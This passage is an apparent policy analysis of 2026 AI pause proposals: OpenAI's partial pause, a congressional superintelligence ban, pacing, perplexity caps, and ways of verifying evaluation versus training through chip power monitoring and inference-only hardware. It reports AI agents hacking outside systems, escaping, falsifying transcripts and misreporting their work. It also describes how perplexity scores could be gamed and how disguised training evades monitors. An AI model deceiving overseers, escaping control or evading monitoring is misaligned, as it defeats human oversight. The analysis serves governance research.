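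Anthropic also paused some work. It stopped outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal hacking evaluations, and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of its RL had resumed, though some environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic had been more confident two weeks earlier, when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported its position that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

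Axios also wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping", which fairly describes their overall progress. On 3 September, 16 days after its statement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable widely available model and its first at the critical level for hacking. OpenAI had strengthened its protections before the release, so the speed doesn't prove that it was careless. But the public had a more capable model within a month of the first warning. The two-week stop to some RL did little to slow progress at the frontier, and research, smaller training runs and evaluations all continued.

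OpenAI also decided for itself which models and workloads to stop and set the security standard for restarting them. It said it would resume the largest run after establishing "more evidence of alignment", but named no test or score. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, yet some Astra training continued. OpenAI could reply that it had only failed to rule out the critical level, and that the work that continued already met its new security requirements. Both replies are reasonable, but no independent party had the authority to accept or reject them.

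Outsiders could not check much of this. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack were out of scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and praise the access they received, which included more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgements while drafting. A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter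 suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents.

The evidence supports calling the August pause a partial safety stoppage at one company. It was costly and restricted dangerous work, but it was not designed to hold capabilities at a fixed level, and the escape in September showed that its safeguards were incomplete. The length of the pause is uncertain. Condon dates OpenAI's first halt to July, when the company stopped risky inference, while the company's figure of two weeks covers only RL on models intended for deployment. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced when it resumed.

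## July to December 2026: a pause bill and proposals to limit the pace of progress

In September 2026 two members of Congress proposed a law to take decisions like OpenAI's away from the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate (S. 5493) on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House (H.R. 10538) the next day. Their first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, came from Sanders's office on 3 September. It cited the summer's break-ins and the companies' written promises to stop development, and said that no company had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. That criticism was harsh on OpenAI, which had announced its partial pause 16 days earlier. But OpenAI had chosen the scope, length and end of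 its pause itself, and on the day of the announcement it released GPT-6 Astra.

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI made different proposals that autumn. These proposals would let training continue but limit how fast AI improves or how capable it may become.

### What the bill would stop

The bill combines a temporary pause with permanent bans. The pause covers "advanced" AI systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

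The threshold is the same as the EU's, but a developer that crossed it would have to stop, rather than take on extra duties as in the EU. Including integer operations closes a small loophole, since a developer could otherwise lower its total by changing the kind of arithmetic its chips perform. Much training would remain legal under the bill. Pre-training on the scale of Reflection AI's Beam model, for example, takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the permitted amount. A developer whose half-trained model had used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the pause began could argue that the model was not yet an advanced system, and continue training until just below the limit.

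A new official, the Secretary of Artificial Intelligence, would adjust the threshold every year. This could offset algorithmic progress, which lets developers do more each year under a fixed cap. But the secretary could not adjust the threshold until the department existed, and the pause is meant to last only until then.

The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would have no fixed end date, and ending it would not require anyone to show that any particular model was safe. The staffing condition is strange because a president who disliked the pause would have to appoint a secretary and build the department to end it, while senators who liked the pause could prolong it by delaying confirmations. Federal departments also rarely fill every post. The 2014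 pause on virus research was planned to last one year but lasted more than three, even though it needed no new department.

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would submit plans before developing a system and obtain final approval before "public deployment", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If approval applies only to public deployment, a company could use a model internally without approval. The department would still monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

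The penalties are much harsher than those in the state laws. Company decision-makers and people acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report on the bill. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, be dissolved and forfeit assets. The sponsors call these company penalties the "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

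### Whether a company could test an unreleased model

Suppose a company finished training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the week before the pause began and has not released it. Staff want to keep running it to test whether it could help someone design a virus. They would not change the weights, so this would not be training or fine-tuning. But the pause forbids deploying the model, and the sponsors' summary and announcements mention no exemption for evaluation or safety research. The company therefore needs to know whether running a model on its own computers counts as deployment.

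There is a reasonable argument that "deploy" in the bill's pause covers internal testing. The bill's separate ban on systems with certain dangerous traits covers deploying them "either internally or externally", in the words of Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that works through the bill's text. Courts normally give a word the same meaning throughout a statute. If "deploy" also includes internal deployment in the pause, staff who run an unreleased model may be breaking the law, whatever their purpose. This reading also fits the bill's history, because the models that broke into other organisations' computers that summer were mostly unreleased and under test.

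However, deploying a model ordinarily means putting it to use, which a company that is still testing it has not yet done. The pause provision lists training, modifying and fine-tuning, but not running or testing. The ban on dangerous traits also forbids possession, which suggests that the drafters knew how to prohibit every use of a system when they wanted to. In a release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors describe the pause as lasting until the country has "rigorous federal testing", so it would be odd for them to stop all testing in the meantime. Where a criminal statute remains ambiguous, American courts are supposed to favour the defendant.

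The second argument is much stronger when a small team runs a short test than when a company gives the model to 2,000 engineers and says it is evaluating their experience. A court could handle both cases sensibly by counting use for the company's work as deployment but not counting measurement.

But the company's lawyers would have to advise their clients before any court had ruled, and those clients could go to prison, so many lawyers would probably tell staff to stop testing. Similarly, in 2014, scientists who studied circulating flu viruses received orders to stop, although the government later explained that most surveillance could continue.

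The meaning of "modify" is just as uncertain. It might cover only changes to the weights, like the words on either side of it. But training and fine-tuning already cover nearly every such change, so "modify" adds little unless it has a wider meaning, perhaps like the one in California's SB 1047, which included giving a model new tools. Under that wider meaning, an evaluator who connected the model to hacking software would be modifying it.

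| Activity during the pause | Narrow reading: deploying means offering to others, modifying means changing weights | Wide reading: deploying includes internal use, modifying includes adding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Running a benchmark on the unreleased model | Allowed | Forbidden, unless testing is not "use" |
| Giving it new hacking tools for a test | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Letting engineers use it to write code | Allowed | Forbidden |
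| Fine-tuning it to reveal dangerous abilities | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Running a benchmark on a model already released | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning a released model to refuse dangerous requests | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last row is a problem on either reading. If a public chatbot gave good advice on making poisons, its developer could filter the answers or withdraw the product, but could not retrain the model. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it would not be ready until the end of the pause.

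The definition of deployment in New York's June 2025 bill could settle most of the cases in the table. The bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment but made an exception for evaluation. A pause that used this definition would stop a company's engineers from using the model in their work but would still allow benchmark tests. It would also need containment rules for tests that involve hacking tools, and a permit for fine-tuning that makes a model safer or reveals what it can do.

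### When a test reveals a banned trait

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from 3 September, defined this to include a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might have covered models already on sale. By 23 September the sponsors were describing superintelligence as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

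A second permanent ban would cover systems much closer to existing models. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Press accounts of the bill also mention a system's capacity to deceive humans, evade shutdown, change its own functions, carry out unauthorised cyberattacks and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

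People discover most of these traits through evaluation. Suppose the company with the unreleased model asks it to invent a better training method, and the model succeeds. The company now has good evidence that it possesses a banned system. If staff keep the weights long enough to repeat the test, they are knowingly keeping a banned system.

This gives a company a reason not to run the test. A company that suspected the truth could still be guilty without a test, since recklessness in American criminal law generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, but a suspicion is much harder to prove than a test result. A better rule would give the company a short period to report the result and lock the weights, and would protect it from prosecution if it did. The department's role in supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests that the sponsors expect something like this, because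 a developer would have to keep the system for some time to fix it.

The word "displays" also creates problems. Evaluators can get many models to deceive someone by designing a situation that encourages deception. SB 53 excludes deception in such tests from its definition of an incident. Without a similar exclusion, a model could become illegal because it deceived someone in a test. The word also might not cover a model that refuses to help with weapons design until an evaluator removes its refusals. That model has the capacity, but arguably has not displayed it in the form the company uses.

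Reason argues that the ban would outlaw today's frontier models. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in September that AI models can "automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites an estimate from METR, the evaluation organisation, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, as Reason says, but the bill would ban the capacity to automate research at any speed.

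Tom's Guide is more measured, saying that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both views could be right, because a small customer-service model has none of the six traits, while the models that Anthropic and OpenAI use for research could well have several. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. Both would be easier to guarantee if the bill specified how much of the research process a model must be able to automate before it becomes illegal.

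### Objections to the bill and the sponsors' answers

Some critics oppose any ban of this kind. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called it "a profound mistake" in a statement (ITIF, 2026), arguing that better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Reason objects that the bill punishes people for what a system could do, before it has harmed anyone, even if they did not mean to break the law. Others sympathise with the aim. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

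Casar told people who would rely on the companies that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. Sanders, accused of alarmism, told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes endorsements of the bill from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself.

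The most common objection is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control, noting that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. This is a reasonable plan for a permanent ban, but the pause would start immediately, perhaps years before any agreement. The sponsors need to argue that the American lead is large enough, or the danger serious enough, to justify stopping alone until then.

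The bill's prospects changed in November, when the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original House sponsors, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day 1". But the bill will expire at the end of this Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", could veto it. His administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

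Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and does not define it.

A definition based on training and evaluation would be difficult to write. When an AI agent reads experimental results and proposes a new training method, it only produces output, and its weights stay the same. Another program then trains the next model. A ban on only the training step would still let the agent do the research, while banning the research would require a way to distinguish agents that design training methods from agents that fix ordinary software. Evaluators would also need an exception, since the obvious way to test for self-improvement is to let a model try it.

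### Limiting the pace of progress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a speed limit on self-improvement instead of a ban. In essays published in September and November 2026, he argued for pacing, which slows the growth of capability without halting training. He also proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, and a White House accord includes a similar measure. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July, also does not specify any activity that developers would have to stop.

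Embedded evaluators could help with several of the difficulties described so far. If they can see unreleased models, a law's definition of deployment matters much less. They could find out whether a company was training on transcripts it had labelled as test results. They could also ask for a test to stop, which nobody outside OpenAI could do in early July, when its agents were looking for ways onto the internet.

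The usefulness of embedded evaluators would depend largely on their terms of access. The investigators who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident worked within limits the company had set. An embedded evaluator with similar terms would learn more by staying longer, but might grow reluctant to offend the company. The arrangement would be stronger if the evaluators worked for a public body and could report to it without the company's permission.

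A limit on the pace of progress requires a way to measure it, and METR's estimate for Anthropic shows that the choice of measure can determine whether a company exceeds the limit. If the earlier rate of improvement is set at 1, the recent rate is 2. METR attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, so AI accounts for between 0.5 and 1 of the total. Anthropic would exceed a limit of 1.5 on all progress but be well within the same limit on progress that comes from AI, although its models would be improving just as fast.

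The second version is closer to what people mean by self-improvement, but it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI. Each company could make its own estimate, and would have a reason to overstate what its human researchers contributed. A limit on total progress is easier to check and harder to argue around, but it would also slow improvements that people made without AI.

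The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues for a much broader pause that covers all AI research and development. This would include the progress that continues when only large training runs stop, such as better algorithms, thousands of small experiments, and new software around existing models. How the pause treats evaluation would matter more than under any of the other proposals, because testing a frontier model is a kind of AI research, as is most safety work. Without an exception for evaluation and safety work, people would learn little more about existing models during the pause. An exception would make these the only legal reasons to experiment on a model, so every research team would want its project to qualify.

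Pacing relies less on whether work is labelled testing, training or development. If a company improves its scaffolding during tests and its models become more capable as a result, the improvement counts toward the limit whatever the company called the work. But pacing requires timely measurement, because training continues while evaluators work and a company might pass a dangerous level before they notice. In a complete pause, evaluators could spend a year on a difficult test without a stronger model overtaking the one they were studying. Such overtaking was a problem for Anthropic's laboratory trial. Under pacing, progress would have to be slow enough for the evaluations to keep up, and nobody can say in advance how slow that is.

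### A cap on capability, measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

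Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. An evaluator takes a passage that a person has written, shows it to the model one token at a time, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

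Suppose the passage is "The experiment failed again", and each word is one token.

| Token | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| experiment | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| failed | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| again | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2.24 |

Model A's predictions are about as uncertain, on average, as a choice among three equally likely words, and Model B's are about as uncertain as a choice among roughly two. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Since lower perplexity means a better model, a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity. If laboratories set the first limit at 2.5, a developer could train Model A freely but would have to show its safeguards before training a model as good as Model B.

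A perplexity limit solves a problem with the 2023 open letter, which was that nobody could compare a model's power with GPT-4's before the model existed. Developers can forecast perplexity fairly well from the size of a training run, so they would usually know beforehand whether a run would reach the limit. A perplexity limit also accounts for better pre-training methods. If a new method cuts the compute needed by two thirds, a developer can use it to build a better model under a compute cap, but only to reach the same limit for less money under a perplexity cap.

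The test also takes little compute. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, measuring perplexity on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used by the evaluation in the first section's worked example. The test is safe because the model writes nothing and uses no tools, so it has no opportunity to break into another company's servers. It also leaves no transcripts of successful attempts for the developer to train on.

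Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning (RL).

The first and third are closely connected. Perplexity mainly reflects pre-training. RL can make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting web pages. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore stop pre-training and spend the rest of its budget on RL. Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models suggests the gains could be large. That would be unfortunate, because OpenAI's agents learned some of their worst habits during RL in the months before the Hugging Face attack.

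Perplexity also does not capture gains from running a model for longer. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the best models completed much longer tasks when given larger token budgets, although their weights, and therefore their perplexity, did not change.

### Whether the measurement can be trusted

A developer could game perplexity. Suppose Model B's developer adds a small program that halves every probability and spreads the remaining half evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each correct token then gets almost exactly half its former probability, so the model's perplexity doubles, from 2.24 to about 4.47. Model B now appears weaker than Model A, but it still ranks tokens in the same order, and the developer can recover the original probabilities with a line of arithmetic whenever it wants to use the model.

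An evaluator who had the weights and the code would find this trick quickly. A subtler trick would be to train the model itself to be slightly underconfident, which would leave no separate program to find. The evaluator could test for this by briefly fine-tuning the model on ordinary text and checking whether its perplexity fell. Fine-tuning would change the weights, so the agreement would need to permit some training for measurement, even for a model that had already reached the limit.

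Honest developers could get different numbers too, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 25 tokens and has a perplexity of 3. Another splits it into 20 tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability. The second model's perplexity is 3 to the power of 25/20, or about 3.95, although both predict the passage equally well. The usual remedy is to divide the passage's log probability by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. An agreement would have to specify this method. It would also have to specify the texts, because a model will have lower perplexity on the kinds of writing it has seen most.

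Laboratories could add other tests, such as hacking exercises or week-long programming projects, to measure what perplexity leaves out. These tests come closer to the abilities people worry about, but they bring back all the difficulties of running agents safely. A developer that wanted a low score could also easily get one by setting a token limit too small for the task, and then accurately report that its model had failed.

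In ordinary benchmarking a developer wants a high score, and evaluators watch for models that have already seen the answers. A capability cap gives the developer a reason to want a low score, so evaluators would have to look for underperformance, choose the tools and token budgets themselves, and test the most capable version of the model with its refusals removed. Models could also distort the results. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July, and in some internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

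A cap would also make testing compulsory, because a laboratory that stopped evaluating its models could not show that it was below the limit. The agreement would have to require tests at set intervals during training, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did. Someone other than the company being limited should run them too. If the evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside companies tested every laboratory's models on the same undisclosed texts and tasks, the results would be comparable, and it would be harder for a developer to prepare a model to do badly on them.

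## 2023 to 2026: whether an inspector or a chip can tell evaluation from training

An evaluator who works inside a company can ask what a computing job is for and look at the results, but a foreign inspector may have much less information. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training, and an American company tells a Chinese inspector that the 10,000 chips in one of its data centres are only running tests on a finished model. The inspector needs some way to check this, preferably without taking a copy of the model.

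### What an inspector could observe

From outside the machines, an inspector could measure the power the chips draw and the traffic between them. Measuring memory use requires software on the machines. If the company cooperated, the inspector could also read its logs, or choose samples of its computations and rerun them.

| | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning (RL) | Evaluation or customer use |
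|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The same cycle on every chip, with a brief weight update | Like inference on most chips, like training on the rest | Inference only; follows demand if the users are customers |
| Traffic between chips | Constant exchange of weight changes | Transcripts to the chips that compute updates, new weights back | Mostly prompts and answers; the weights arrive once |
| Memory | Weights and several times as much data for updating them | The extra data only on chips that compute updates | Weights and the text in progress |
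| Logs | Prediction errors and a series of checkpoints | Tasks, scores and a series of checkpoints | Tasks and scores, or customer requests, for one checkpoint |
| Re-run samples | Repeating a stretch of training gives the same new weights | Answers match weights that keep changing | Answers match one set of weights |

Training a model with 100 billion parameters by a common method takes about 1.6 terabytes of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter, because the optimiser stores the next change to each weight and running averages of past changes. Running the same model takes only about 0.2 terabytes for the weights, plus memory for the text it is processing. But the company writes the logs and controls the software that reports how much memory a chip is using.

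A re-run is harder to fake. The inspector picks a recorded prompt and answer, runs the declared weights on them again, and compares the probability of each token with the company's record. The probabilities should match closely, with small differences because chips round differently. This can happen in a sealed room at the data centre, so the weights need not leave. The check works only if the company records everything and the inspector chooses the samples. The inspector also has to know how many chips there are, because the company could otherwise keep accurate records for most of them and none for the rest.

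### Recognising training by its power use

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outsider could recognise training from a chip's power supply alone. A training step consists of a forward pass like the one in inference, a backward pass that calculates the changes to the weights, and an update by the optimiser. Memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, limits the optimiser update, so the chip's power draw dips briefly in a recognisable way.

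Researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip common in AI data centres, and took recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 workloads that did not involve AI. From five seconds of data, a classifier could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise with a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra check for the dip in power raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

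*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that chips already report, such as temperature and power, to detect training. Its data covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, as well as 40 kinds of inference and 19 other programs. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the method averaged 98% accuracy but fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. It needs no new equipment, but it is less trustworthy because a company could replay old readings while its chips did something else.

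Both classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a monitor using recordings of only the operator's declared work, inference and idling, and had it raise an alarm at anything else. An inspector using this method need not guess how a company might disguise its training. The monitor detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had hidden among periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

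The method depends on good recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice. But if a company secretly trained a model while the inspector made the recordings, the monitor could later miss training without any sign of a fault. The inspector can test the monitor on known training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every fault.

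At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. The inspector could ignore alarms on single chips, since a large pre-training run would set off thousands at once, but might then miss small runs. Both power-probe studies used a single H200, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, so their accuracy may not hold across a whole data centre. Both studies tested fine-tuning or similar training, and neither included RL.

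### Why RL is the hard case

Much of the computation in RL is inference, which large runs do on separate chips. In the RL run for Reflection AI's Beam model, roughly 80% of the chips generated rollouts and did not update any weights, so a probe on any of them would correctly detect inference. An inspector who could see only those chips could not tell the run from a large evaluation or heavy customer use.

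The traffic is more revealing, because the chips that generate rollouts need new weights after every update. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full copy of Beam is about a terabyte, while the 1.28 billion tokens in the first section's worked example are only about 5 gigabytes as text. If an inspector limited the connection between the two groups of chips to one gigabit per second, the text would take about 40 seconds to cross and the weights more than two hours. Customers would hardly notice this limit, but it would slow ordinary RL badly. A company could send smaller changes instead of all the weights, so the limit would make RL more expensive without preventing it.

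*Article VII* of the draft treaty that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on this kind of limit. The international agency could restrict the speed and delay of connections between chips to let inspectors tell permitted inference from prohibited training. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

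Re-running samples could also expose RL. In an evaluation, answers from Monday and Friday should match the same weights. In an RL run, the weights change many times between those days, so Friday's answers would not match the checkpoint the company declared on Monday.

None of these methods helps with a developer that runs tasks during the pause, stores the transcripts and trains on them later, because every sample matches when the inspector re-runs it. No physical measurement taken while the job runs would distinguish it from an evaluation. The job becomes part of training if the company later trains on the transcripts, which it may not have decided to do yet, so the inspector would have to track the transcripts for as long as they exist.

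That requires access to people and records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to give American and Chinese inspectors physical access to leading AI companies and read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. It predicts that inspectors could check detailed rules, including limits on post-training. They would probably learn where the transcripts went, but they would also learn a great deal about a rival country's technology.

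One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would avoid the classification problem for a short time by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside users. An inspector would then only have to check whether a chip was serving customers. But the rule would leave companies no compute for testing their own unreleased models. Exempting those tests would help, but the inspector would again have to distinguish them from reinforcement learning.

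### Putting the rule into the chip

If inspectors can't reliably recognise forbidden work, governments could try to make the chips incapable of it. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed adding a tamper-resistant mechanism to AI chips that would check compliance with rules agreed by several countries and enforce them. Its design would be public so that each country could verify that the mechanism did nothing else.

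A 2025 proposal for a global "compute pause button" combined several controls to prevent dangerous training runs. Chips would have a tamper-proof limit on FLOP, a lock on which models they could run, and a licensing system that worked offline. Governments would track chips, components and users, and regulations would require compliance and allow independent checks of it. The FLOP limit is the weakest of these controls for telling evaluation from training, because a chip that only counts operations would stop a safety test as readily as a training run. A lock on models is more precise, since it lets a test run for as long as the evaluator needs.

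In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, explained it in an interview, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The United States and China would stop the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years, in four steps:

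1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They make "inference-only" chips instead, which run approved models.
3. Governments find and register the existing training-capable chips, check that nobody is training on them, and retire them as the new chips arrive.
4. Some training-capable chips may stay in use in what Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by three of the paper's authors, calls "scientific preserves". These would be under international control, and researchers there would have to declare their work and let others see it.

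The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing them, and it buys its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. PauseAI's *building the pause button* puts the price of such a machine at $200 million and notes that they already have remote kill switches.

### What makes a chip unsuitable for training

Training requires a chip to do everything inference does, and also to keep intermediate results from the forward pass, perform the backward pass, write new weights, and exchange the changes quickly with many other chips. A designer can make training impractical by leaving out or restricting any of these additional abilities.

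Making a chip good at inference does not by itself prevent its use for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that people could probably repurpose some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. Others may be unusable for training because they carry out operations in an inflexible order. The paper rates the feasibility of suitable inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years.

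AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains that inference has two stages. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which is limited mainly by the speed of its memory. Chip makers have begun building separate hardware for the two stages. A chip that only generates answers can be very different from a training chip, but one that reads prompts is much more similar. Amazon now uses chips it designed for training to read prompts, according to Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium*. Inspectors would therefore need to examine designs for prompt-reading chips most carefully.

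Another approach is to fix a single model's weights permanently in the chip, as the Canadian company Taalas does. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the company's first product, which contains a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. By proportion, a model the size of Beam would need more than 60 such chips. Nobody can retrain the weights, and the owner has to buy new hardware to change models. Analysts in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* consider this a serious commercial drawback. It would matter less during a pause, when there would be no new frontier models to switch to.

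Even these chips can run a modified model. The ordinary memory that holds the text in progress can also hold adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour. Somebody would have to train the adapters on other hardware first.

### What evaluators could still do

Under a hardwired pause, evaluators could keep testing approved models by prompting them. They could ask a model to design a virus, give it hacking tools in a sandbox, or let it work for weeks on one problem, because none of this changes the weights.

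Testing an unapproved model would be harder. Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips could be set to run only models that had passed some safety standards. But testers have to run a model to find out whether it passes. The half-trained model from the first section would have no approval when the pause began, so its first tests would have to run on older chips or in a preserve.

Some tests also need gradients, which are computed in the backward pass and show how a small change to each weight would affect the output. Evaluators use them when they fine-tune a model to reveal its full ability. Some interpretability methods need them, as do programs that search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. All of this work would have to move to the preserves.

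| Work | Inference-only chip locked to approved models | Scientific preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting an approved model | Possible | Not needed |
| Testing new scaffolding around it | Possible | Not needed |
| Testing a half-trained or merged model | Not possible without approval | Possible |
| Fine-tuning to reveal dangerous abilities | Not possible | Possible |
| Research that needs gradients | Not possible | Possible |
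| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Not possible | Possible |

The preserves would need enough chips for all this work, including fine-tuning tests as large as those Anthropic had in mind in 2023. Their managers would also have to tell evaluation from development, like everyone else who has tried to define a pause, because a researcher might use an elicitation project to develop a better model. But they would have the advantage of knowing where all the training was happening, and they could keep the resulting weights inside the preserve.

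A safety fix could take longer to reach the public. If evaluators found a dangerous flaw in a model built into millions of chips, its developer would have to replace the chips to replace the model. If the rules allowed, the developer could instead send out an adapter trained in a preserve.

The chips would not stop people from getting more out of approved models through inference scaling, which *Beyond Training* (2026) argues can bring models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to frontier-level capability. Inference-only chips could make this much cheaper. Taalas says its first chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as fast as an H200 running the same small model. At those speeds, generating 50 million tokens, the larger budget in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, would take about 49 minutes on the Taalas chip and two and a half days on the H200. Evaluators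 would have to repeat their tests as the chips improved, and governments might have to withdraw approval from a model that became dangerous with a larger budget.

### Objections to a hardwired pause

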